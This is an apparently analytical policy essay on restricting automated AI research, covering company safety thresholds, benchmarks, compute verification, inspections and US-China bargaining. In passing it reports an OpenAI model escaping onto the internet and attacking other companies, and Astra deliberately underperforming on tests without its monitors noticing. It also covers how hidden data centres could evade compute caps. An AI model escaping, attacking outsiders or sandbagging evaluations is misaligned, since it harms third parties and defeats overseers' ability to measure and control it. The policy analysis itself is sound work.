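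A ban on AI that can do research would treat everyone equally if everyone obeyed it, but it would also make cheating more rewarding. In the original example, the leader's advantage stops growing after six months because the rival automates too. If the rival obeyed a ban, a cheat moving ten times as fast would keep gaining nine months of progress every month until someone found out. A monopoly project would be better placed to respond, since it would already have automated its own research. This is probably the best argument for accepting the project's power, but it only works if the project's members trust the people who control it.

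| Restriction | Who may still do the restricted thing | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Flat training cap | Nobody, apart from projects with an exemption | Developers below the cap, owners of many chips, and the governments that grant exemptions |
| Training cap with licences | Companies with a licence | Large established companies |
| Ban on AI able to do research | Nobody legally | Sellers of permitted AI, and anyone who cheats without detection |
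| Monopoly project | The project | The governments that control it, and to a lesser extent outsiders who receive its permitted AI |
| Use limit with a waiting period | Any company after the wait, or immediately with older models | Companies just behind the leader, and foreign rivals if only one country adopts the limit |

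## Defining automated AI research precisely enough to restrict it

Most rules on automated AI research need to distinguish it from everything else AI does. A reader of Forethought's note on differential AI development objected that a bright line would be difficult to draw, and asked whether anyone had outlined a definition. The leading AI companies have each written something close to a definition, because their safety policies call for extra precautions once a model becomes good enough at AI research. They have had to define that threshold and judge their own models against it.

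### Where the companies draw the line

The table gives the main wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but the company still relied on it to assess its Astra model in September 2026 (*Path to Astra*).

| Company | Test of ability | Test of speed |
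|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |
| OpenAI, High level | As useful as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | None |
| OpenAI, Critical level | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
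| Google | Models can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" improving AI, at comparable cost | Use of AI leads to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it meets either the speed test or the ability test, and the same is true of OpenAI's Critical level. Google treats speed and ability as separate levels and recommends stricter security for full automation.

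The companies' speed thresholds differ widely. Anthropic illustrates its threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, with a company whose compute and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9², or 81 times. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the 2024 rate. On the same figures, a full year at that rate would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times, though OpenAI requires the rate to last only several months. A company that automation had made three times as fast, and that was still accelerating, would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Google's threshold uses the word "substantially", which could mean either rate.

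The ability tests would also need revision before a treaty could use them. Google's "any team" might mean at least one team or every team, which are very different achievements. Anthropic and OpenAI measure models against their own staff, but a small company's researchers may be easier to replace than a large one's, so the same model could meet the threshold at one company and not at another. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman" research scientist from the narrow superhuman performance that models already have.

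The companies wrote these thresholds mainly to trigger safeguards. At its threshold, Anthropic commits to pursue the goals on its public safety roadmap, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Google would review risky internal uses of the model but would not have to stop developing it. OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed to contain the risk, but only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. Each company judges for itself whether the conditions apply and when it may continue. Under a treaty, an outside body could close a research programme after finding that a model had reached the threshold, so the company would have much more reason to dispute that finding.

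### How the companies have applied their thresholds

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its safety policy in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two thresholds, one for the ability to automate entry-level research and one for the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered much of what the threshold would have required. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic writes that an earlier or easier-to-measure one may be sensible.

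Anthropic has revised the remaining threshold twice since it rewrote the policy in February. In April it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity. In July it addressed a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual pace as good ideas ran out, but AI tools kept it steady. AI would then have doubled progress relative to what would otherwise have happened, without changing the observed pace. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because such a doubling might only keep the pace steady. That makes sense for a company watching for an intelligence explosion, but a regulator worried about people losing oversight of research might want the opposite answer. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

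METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which puts the company close to the threshold in its own policy. Whether Anthropic has crossed it depends partly on the baseline. To cross it, the rate of improvement must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before it had such help.

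OpenAI's position in September was also hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored below the company's indicative threshold for High on a test of research debugging. Yet Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist regarded Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted, and Latent Space's own testers judged it a fully capable AI engineer. Within a week of the release, Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did. These claims are compatible, because an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer and much of the agents' work could still be routine. But an outsider who knew only the threshold's wording and the three-to-one figure could reasonably have concluded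 that OpenAI had reached High.

The companies mostly make these judgements themselves. The May essay on OpenAI's red line notes that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside group had evaluated. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's policy, finds that the policy relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. METR's work with Anthropic is an exception.

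Outside experts might not settle the matter, as a dispute over hacking showed in July. After an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, one expert thought the Critical level for cybersecurity might require an even more severe kind of vulnerability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked (Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026)). OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September, after more tests, and released it with stronger safeguards. Hacking should be easier to judge than research, because testers can check whether an attack works.

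### Measuring research ability

Benchmarks are the easiest measure to repeat. For its debugging test, OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so chance could decide whether a model falls above or below a legal limit of 80%. A regulator would also struggle to give the same test to a rival's model, since the bugs come from OpenAI's confidential code.

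In another of OpenAI's tests, a model gets one H100 chip and must train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. The score is the percentage cut in the original training time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, or about 3.6 times the original speed. Astra did better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, but OpenAI cautions that success at this scale does not show that a model can design and run frontier training.

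Tests also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI moved to its current tests partly because Monorepo-Bench was nearing saturation, and because another test, OPQA, contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. It has also replaced saturated tasks in MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions it first published in 2024. General tests have become saturated too. Latent Space reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A treaty that named a particular benchmark would probably still be in force after the benchmark had stopped being useful. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate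 tests kept changing.

A developer facing a ban would also have a motive to make its model underperform on tests. In an artificial exercise where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it.

Time horizons take longer to saturate, because evaluators can keep adding longer tasks. In February METR estimated that GPT-5.2 could succeed half the time on software tasks that take people about 6.6 hours. A law would have to specify the required success rate, because a model's horizon is much shorter if it has to succeed nearly every time. Longer tests are also slow and expensive to develop, because evaluators have to time experts on the same tasks, which can last for weeks.

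A regulator could learn more about actual use from the share of a company's research done by AI, but companies count that share differently. Anthropic's figure for August was 26%, weighted by staff time. OpenAI's figure is three days of agents' work for each human day, which would make AI's share about 75% if all days counted equally. A 50% limit would therefore have stopped OpenAI but not Anthropic, even though these figures don't show which company had automated more. Either company could also change its share by reclassifying work.

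The speed of progress is the measure closest to what Forethought fears, but an acceleration can be measured only after it has begun. OpenAI calls its own speed test a "lagging indicator" for this reason. The effect of automation is also hard to separate from that of extra chips and staff. A rule that applied only once the speed of progress had doubled would take effect late, but a regulator could reasonably use benchmarks as an early warning and measured speed to check that warning.

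GovAI recommends that companies also report whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. This would help because the other measures give little weight to how important the work is. An AI system may spend less time choosing the design of the next model than doing a week's worth of routine testing.

### Five hard cases

A use limit has to define an activity rather than an ability. A broad definition would cover any work by AI that helps make a future frontier model more capable. A narrow one would cover only changes to the next model or its training that AI chooses without human review. The table applies both definitions to five tasks that a company might give a model.

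| Task | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Writing unit tests for training code | Restricted | Allowed |
| Tuning training settings automatically | Restricted | Restricted |
| Producing training data | Restricted | Restricted unless people review the data |
| Grading another model's answers during training | Restricted | Restricted unless people review the grades |
| Proposing a new architecture | Restricted | Allowed if a person approves it |

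Unit tests are short programs that check whether a piece of code works. They help make the next model better, since a bug can ruin a training run, but programmers write them for every kind of software. A law that banned them would be very hard to defend, so the broad definition needs at least an exemption for routine engineering.

Automatic tuning searches for good values of settings such as the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights. Simple programs did this long before language models could. The narrow definition would forbid it, because the program picks the values and nobody checks each one. Lawmakers could exempt tuning, but an engineer can make almost anything a setting, including the number of layers in a network and how they connect, so a program that tunes enough settings is designing an architecture.

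A limit that relies on human review would have to define what counts as reviewing training data. A model can write millions of examples, far more than anyone could read, so people might choose the instructions and check a sample of a few hundred. If that counts as review, the limit will hardly affect companies; otherwise, they will have to give up a common way of producing training data.

Grading is difficult to classify because an AI model can grade another model's answers either to train it or to test it. In reinforcement learning, the grades serve as the reward, so they determine what the model being trained learns. After training, the same grader could give the same grades to the same answers as part of a safety test. An inspector who saw only the grader at work could not tell the two uses apart, and would have to find out where the grades went.

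The narrow definition works worst for model architecture. A better architecture might cut the compute needed for training several times over, as the transformer did, yet a company could adopt one invented by AI as long as an employee approved it. The same definition forbids routine tuning. This outcome might be acceptable to someone who wants people to stay in charge of research, but it makes little sense as a way to slow progress.

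A treaty could instead classify tasks by how much they matter. It might allow unit tests and tuning within set ranges, but restrict the use of AI to design architectures, training algorithms or reward schemes. This would settle most current cases. But companies would look for ways to break a restricted project into permitted tasks, and the list would need frequent updates. Anthropic can revise its own threshold every few months, but rival governments would have to negotiate each change. Limiting the total compute a company uses for experiments would avoid these arguments, but it would also slow human research.

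### Whether a general model can lack research skill

A capability ban would be much easier to accept if developers could make a model that was excellent at programming and science but poor at AI research. OpenAI's Astra, however, beat its predecessor on research debugging and on training small models as well as on hacking, as one would expect if these skills share most of their foundations. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking and is very strong at mathematics, yet its debugging score is below the threshold for High. That difference may only mean that OpenAI set the threshold for research higher.

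Training a model to refuse certain requests hides a skill without removing it. With OpenAI's standard safeguards against hacking, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a security flaw is real. The version for approved defenders completed 92%. Refusal can therefore keep a skill from the public while the developer keeps full use of it. That would do little to restrict automated research, because the rule is meant to restrain the developer.

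Unlearning trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, but that knowledge has often proved easy to recover. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. This brought accuracy on other such facts back to 88% of its original level.

Leaving the material out of the training data works better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered documents related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material and were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt.

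That last finding is a serious problem for filtering out AI research, since a company could give its model the papers that had been removed. Filtering also suits dangerous biology better, because much of the danger there lies in specialised facts, while AI research relies mostly on general skills. A developer who filtered out everything that teaches those skills would have a much worse general model. Filtering out only papers and code about training language models would damage the model less, but it would probably also be less effective. Forethought worries that third parties would restore the ability to do AI research by fine-tuning, but a company with a strong general model and its own library of research would be better placed to do so.

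Lawmakers cannot yet rely on developers to remove AI research skill from strong general models, so a ban based on what models can do would have to forbid those models or tolerate a good deal of that skill. Lawmakers could choose how much to tolerate.

### The comparison with financial fraud

MacAskill answers the problem of definition by comparing automated AI research to financial fraud, which is illegal although no law can list every form of it. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfect definition. A company that set thousands of copies of its best model to redesign its training method could not plausibly claim to be confused about the rule, even if automatic tuning is hard to classify.

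Fraud law, however, copes with vagueness through institutions that a treaty between rivals may not have. Independent courts decide whether a scheme was fraudulent, and the accused cannot overrule them. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could veto a decision by the treaty's agency, including one against its own companies. A treaty body would also lack the courts' long record of cases, and it would build one slowly because it would have only a handful of companies to regulate. It might have to keep much of the evidence secret, so other companies would learn little from each ruling.

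A bigger difference is intent. Fraud involves deception, which people can usually recognise even in an unfamiliar form. A company can automate its research openly, so a court would have no dishonest act to identify and would have to decide how much automation was "meaningful", which is a question of degree. Victims of fraud also have a reason to complain, whereas nobody loses money when a company automates an experiment. Finally, a court can take years over a fraud case and still order compensation, but if automated research is as fast as MacAskill expects, a ruling that took a year could come too late, after several years' worth of progress.

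With so few companies involved, tax seems a better comparison. Many tax authorities will tell a company in advance how they would treat a complicated transaction, so the company does not have to guess what the law means. MacAskill's permission system could work the same way, with each developer describing a planned training run and getting an answer before starting it. Such a system depends less on a definition and more on an official whom everyone trusts to apply it, which is easier to arrange within one country than between two rivals. If a treaty left the decisions to national regulators, American and Chinese officials could apply the same words in good faith and still allow different research.

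## Checking compliance

Even if American and Chinese officials read a rule the same way, each government would want to verify that the other was obeying it. Caps on training compute are the easiest to verify, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity. Automated research also needs chips, but a use limit depends on the purpose of the work, which outsiders can't see.

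### Counting chips and finding data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten mapped the checks in eight proposals for international AI agreements. They conclude that inspectors would have to track new chips, find existing chips, and make sure nobody uses known chips to break the rules.

Tracking new chips is the easiest part, because only a few companies can make them and TSMC dominates the process for packaging their parts together. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could halt production if they lost track of any. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, since a factory for leading chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

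Existing chips are harder to account for. Governments would declare their data centres when they joined, and inspectors would look for undeclared ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

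How much that matters depends on the size of the hidden sites and on the cap. The table uses the MIRI draft's optimistic assumption that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.

| Hidden H100s | Electricity | Visibility from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 28 hours | 3 years |
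| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits inside a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

A cap at 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to verify than one at 10²⁴, because a site small enough to escape notice would need years to exceed the higher cap, while a container of chips could exceed the lower one in four months. But better methods would reduce this advantage. If they cut the compute needed to a third each year, then after four years 1,000 hidden chips could match the capability of today's 10²⁷ FLOP run in about five months.

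There is little evidence on what satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one program for spotting data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site would make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out with full confidence that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s were hidden. Electricity records could help, but a 10 MW data centre's power use resembles that of a cryptocurrency mine or a round-the-clock factory, and inspectors would need the local utility's cooperation.

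If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to do most of this searching only once, when the agreement began. Any chips they missed then would eventually wear out. Two of the eight proposals, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include no method for finding hidden sites.

### Monitoring what the chips do

Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten record which proposals include each mechanism but do not rate how ready the mechanisms are, so the readiness ratings in the last column below are rough judgements.

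| Mechanism | Proposals that include it (of 8) | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 | Exists: arms control treaties use them |
| Register of chip locations | 7 | Needs little new technology, but no international register exists |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 | Exists, but is reliable only for large sites |
| Inspections on demand at suspicious sites | 6 | Exists in other treaties |
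| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 | Exists: nuclear inspectors use similar ones |
| Sensors on power and network cables | 4 | Prototype: the instruments are ordinary, but this use is experimental |
| Checks built into the chip | 4 | Between prototype and idea: chips have some security features to build on |
| Rerunning parts of a declared training run | 3 | Prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of what a run did | 4 | Idea, with demonstrations only at small scale |
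| Licences that a chip needs in order to keep working | 3 | Idea: researchers have published designs |

Existing mechanisms can show where chips are and whether they are switched on. Mechanisms that would show what a chip is computing without anyone reading the developer's code are mostly unfinished.

One unfinished method is to rerun parts of the training. The developer declares its code and data and saves a copy of the model at regular points during training. Inspectors pick some of the stretches between copies at random, repeat them on hardware they trust, and check that they get nearly the same weights. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer lied about 100 of them. Checking 20 would expose at least one lie with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and would take 2% of the original compute. But this only shows whether the developer told the truth about the declared run.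 To rule out an undeclared run, inspectors would have to account for the rest of every chip's time.

As a last resort, inspectors can have the power cut and confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is why a cap on declared sites is enforceable even with today's technology. Better monitoring would mainly let more of the chips keep running.

### What automated research looks like from outside

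The chips running an automated researcher might have been running the same model an hour earlier to help a customer debug a website. A sensor on the network cable could probably distinguish a large training run from ordinary use, because thousands of chips exchange data constantly during training. It could not distinguish automated research from customer service, since both consist of many copies of a model answering requests. The experiments an automated researcher runs are small training runs, like those that human researchers start every day.

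The amount of automated research a company does is easier to see than its content. A company that wants to run thousands of automated researchers has to divert chips from serving customers or buy more, and the researchers' experiments need chips too. An inspector who knew how the company divided its chips would notice the change without reading any code.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to watch this division closely. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

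(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, ten times as much labour with the same chips makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. METR had attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers would also give them more chips, and that including this effect lowers AI's share to below half. He concludes that the result favours rules restricting research compute. Such rules would also be easier to check, because inspectors would count chips rather than judge tasks. Their weak point is that a company could describe chips that run automated researchers as serving its staff.

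### Checks inside the company

Forethought's note suggests auditing a model's capabilities at regular intervals during training. This could catch research ability before the model was finished, but it may appear only after post-training, or when someone connects the model to better tools. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has similarly said of testing in general that an evaluator who examines only the model may miss what the surrounding software adds (reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). The interval between audits also matters, because if research went ten times as fast as usual, a monthly audit would miss ten months' worth of ordinary progress between checks.

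Financial reports are less intrusive than audits. If a company's research budget shifts from salaries to chips, its research is probably becoming more automated. But the same shift would occur if chips became more expensive or human researchers ran larger experiments, so the figures are better for deciding what to investigate than for proving a violation.

Logs of internal model use come closest to recording the restricted activity. To check compliance with a waiting period, inspectors would need logs that show which model handled each task and when staff first had access to that model. As with rerun training, checking a random sample could expose a large violation, but inspectors would also have to decide whether each sampled task counted as research. Because the company writes the logs, inspectors would need an independent way to check that the logs were complete, such as comparing the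 recorded work with the chips' total activity.

Whistleblowers can reveal what the logs leave out, and five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would protect them. Whistleblowers are less useful against small hidden sites and heavily automated projects, because few people know about them.

### What Anthropic's evaluators have been given

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun, and that it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

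Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

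METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which began before the September promise, is the best evidence of what such access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and saw data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

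The access revealed facts that outsiders could not have known. Anthropic's public risk report in August said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR also learned when unreleased models became available to most staff, which is the date a regulator would need in order to enforce a waiting period.

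But Anthropic controlled much of what METR could see and report. It could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR reached a conclusion. The omission is notable because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with AI's share of research and the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to monitor all three.

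Good access did not produce a precise answer either. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A regulator enforcing a limit of twice the old pace could not have determined whether the company had complied. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, though the report itself was more cautious.

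An evaluator that depends on voluntary access is also in a weak position. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies if it criticised the redactions, and one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A law could fix some of this by giving evaluators a right to the data and having someone other than the company rule on redactions.

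### Whether there are only a handful of developers to watch

Forethought's case for intense oversight depends on very large training runs being too expensive for all but a few developers. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $6.8 billion at the cost per operation of Ricursive Intelligence's $32 million model. Few organisations could afford that, so for now the argument holds for training from scratch.

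A threshold becomes weaker as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the same capability would cost about $84 million after four years, or $21 million if the price of computing also halved every two years. If regulators kept the old threshold, they would still have only a few companies to watch, but many others could build equally capable models beneath it. Lowering the threshold to keep up would soon give regulators many more companies to watch.

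Published weights are a more immediate problem, because someone who starts from an open model does not need a large training run. Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months. A group with a few hundred chips could download one and train it further to do research. A treaty could make the further training illegal by counting the compute used for the original model, but inspectors would have no large run to detect.

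A rule against large automated research programmes would have few targets for longer than a rule against every model able to do research. Anyone can ask an open model to improve a training method, but most organisations could not run thousands of automated researchers with enough chips to test their ideas near the frontier. The few targets would not necessarily cooperate, however, and one of them might be a government project.

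### A regulator at home and an inspector from abroad

Within one country, a regulator can enter a company, demand its records, question staff under oath and punish anyone who lies. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, who are trusted with confidential information. Whistleblowers can report to the regulator, and the law can protect them from dismissal.

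Very little of this carries over to checks between the United States and China. An inspector with employee-like access to Anthropic would learn how the company trains its models, and a Chinese inspector could take that knowledge home. The check could then spread better training methods and cause the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to keep it from other developers, so it would be very unlikely to show that evidence to a rival government. An American employee who told Chinese officials about a secret project might also face prosecution as a spy, unless the treaty obliged both governments to protect such reports.

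Each country could instead inspect its own companies and tell the other only the result. That would protect the secrets, but each government would have to trust its rival's regulator, which may have strong reasons to overlook a violation by a national champion. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how the two countries would check each other's enforcement, or the legal and commercial obstacles to inspection, so their conclusion that declared sites are controllable covers only technical feasibility.

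A treaty that stops frontier training would expose fewer secrets to foreign inspectors, who can confirm that chips are switched off, or are running a model they already know, without learning any new method. The MIRI draft would have inspectors read the training code for medium-sized runs, but those runs would be limited to approved techniques, so the code would contain less worth stealing. Under a use limit or a capability ban, frontier work continues, and inspectors have to examine that work, which contains the most valuable secrets.

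Cryptographic proofs might one day let a company show that it obeyed a rule without revealing anything else. They are better suited to rules about how much a company computed than to rules about what the work was for. Until they are ready, rival countries that want to limit automated research would probably have to limit research chips and leave the finer distinctions to domestic law.

### How the checks compare

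The last column assumes that methods keep improving at roughly the recent pace and that chip production stays concentrated.

| Restriction | What inspectors observe | How intrusive the check is | How long it is likely to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap at 10²⁴ FLOP | Chips, data centres and their workloads | High, because even small clusters need monitoring | Many years for declared sites, but weak from the start against small hidden ones |
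| Training cap at 10²⁷ FLOP | The same, but only at large sites | Moderate | A few years, until small sites can match today's largest runs |
| Ban on AI able to do research | Tests of large models during and after training | High, because testers need unreleased models | A few years at most, and less if developers publish strong models |
| Use limit or waiting period | Logs, staff accounts and dates of internal release | Very high | As long as companies keep honest records, but doubtful between rival states from the start |
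| Limit on research compute | How companies divide their chips | Moderate to high | As long as fast progress needs many chips |
| Limit on the growth of capability | Test results for successive models | High, because it includes unreleased models | Already too imprecise for a strict limit |
| Restricted research | Researchers, publications and training code | Very high, because it reaches individuals | Weak from the start against small groups |
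| Limit on chip production | Factories and shipments | Low for AI developers, high for chip makers | Many years |

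## What governments and companies would accept

Even a rule that inspectors could check would achieve little if the United States, China and the leading companies refused to accept it. MacAskill expects a narrow restriction on automated AI research to win more support than a ban on all frontier training. He is very likely right about companies that make specialised AI. The frontier companies and their governments would benefit less from the narrow rule, and they would have to trust their rivals more than under a ban.

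### Why a narrow rule might win support

In Forethought's note, MacAskill argues that a narrow rule would steer AI research without stifling it. Companies outside the international project could still do advanced research and sell the results. He thinks subsidies and shares in the project might leave some of them better off than they are now. Other countries would share the benefits, so they would have less reason to race.

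Carlsmith, whose March 2026 essay covers restraint in general, also thinks governments are less likely to adopt a scheme with no serious plan for allowing harmless uses and approving further development. But he concedes in a footnote that this isn't obvious, because a total halt is simpler and may be closer to what many supporters of restraint want.

Permitted AI would also reduce the harm from a long agreement. Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of death for someone alive today at about 0.75%, and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, each year of delay has to reduce the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would easily meet that standard. If medical AI developed under the agreement cut the yearly chance of death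 to 0.6%, fewer people alive today would die during the delay.

This favours the narrow rule, but the difference is one of degree, because the MIRI draft also allows medical AI. Carlsmith also suspects that schemes like Aguirre's, which give up only the most dangerous systems, would lose more of AI's benefits than their supporters hope.

### What the narrow rule takes away

Frontier companies badly want to automate their own research, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already automated part of it. MacAskill's rule would reserve further progress in this automation for the international project. The MIRI draft would also deny it to companies, along with the next generation of products, so a company that trusted its rivals to obey would prefer MacAskill's narrower rule. It might prefer a compute cap with no research ban to either, because automated research would remain legal.

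Few companies or governments trust their rivals to obey a ban on automated research. If everyone else obeyed, a cheat could build up an enormous lead, and would be harder to catch than someone breaking a training cap. Carlsmith expects states to start racing again wherever they cannot verify that research has stopped. Each would assume that the others were continuing in secret and do the same, even if all of them respected a limit on compute. The research ban in the MIRI draft has the same problem, but the draft's compute cap would still restrain large training runs.

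A compute cap is also easier to bargain over. If one government proposes 10²⁴ FLOP and another 10²⁶, they can settle on 10²⁵. Finding a halfway point between two readings of "meaningfully automate" is much harder. But a flat cap favours whoever is behind, so the United States and China would probably argue hard over where to set it.

A narrow rule lets frontier training continue, so someone has to examine that training. In an agreement between rival states, this puts company secrets at risk. Carlsmith thinks the leading country might have to give up its lead in methods to get its next model approved. A total halt would avoid this problem.

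### When it pays to hold back

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

In Carlsmith's example, a country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too, since winning lowers the risk and leaves it better placed if humanity survives. If the rival holds back, racing raises the risk by 40 percentage points.

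Suppose the country values a surviving world that it leads at 1 and extinction at 0. Racing is then worth 0.5, assuming it would win. Let s be the value of a world shared with the rival, v the value of a world the rival leads, and q the chance that the rival is secretly racing. Then:

value of holding back = (1 − q) × 0.9 × s + q × 0.4 × v

If the country is sure its rival will comply, q is 0, and holding back is better whenever s is above about 0.56. With s = 0.75 and v = 0.3, holding back is better until the chance that the rival cheats reaches about 32%. If a narrow rule allowed more useful AI and so raised s to 0.85, that threshold would rise to 41%. These values are invented, but they illustrate the tradeoff. A narrow rule makes compliance more attractive, so it can work with somewhat weaker checks, but not with checks so weak that each side expects the other to cheat.

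The example also depends on both governments believing in the danger. If a government thought the risk of extinction was 1% when it raced and 0.5% when nobody did, it would hold back only if a shared world was worth at least 99.5% as much to it as one it led. Carlsmith accepts that such a government might race regardless and would not want an agreement. This is a serious difficulty at present, because President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A government that doubts the danger might still sign an agreement for other reasons, such as fear that its rival would gain a decisive military lead.

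### What they have signed so far

OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies in July. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) calls this the Hugging Face incident. The attacks helped turn the mood towards tighter control, and four sets of official commitments followed between September and November.

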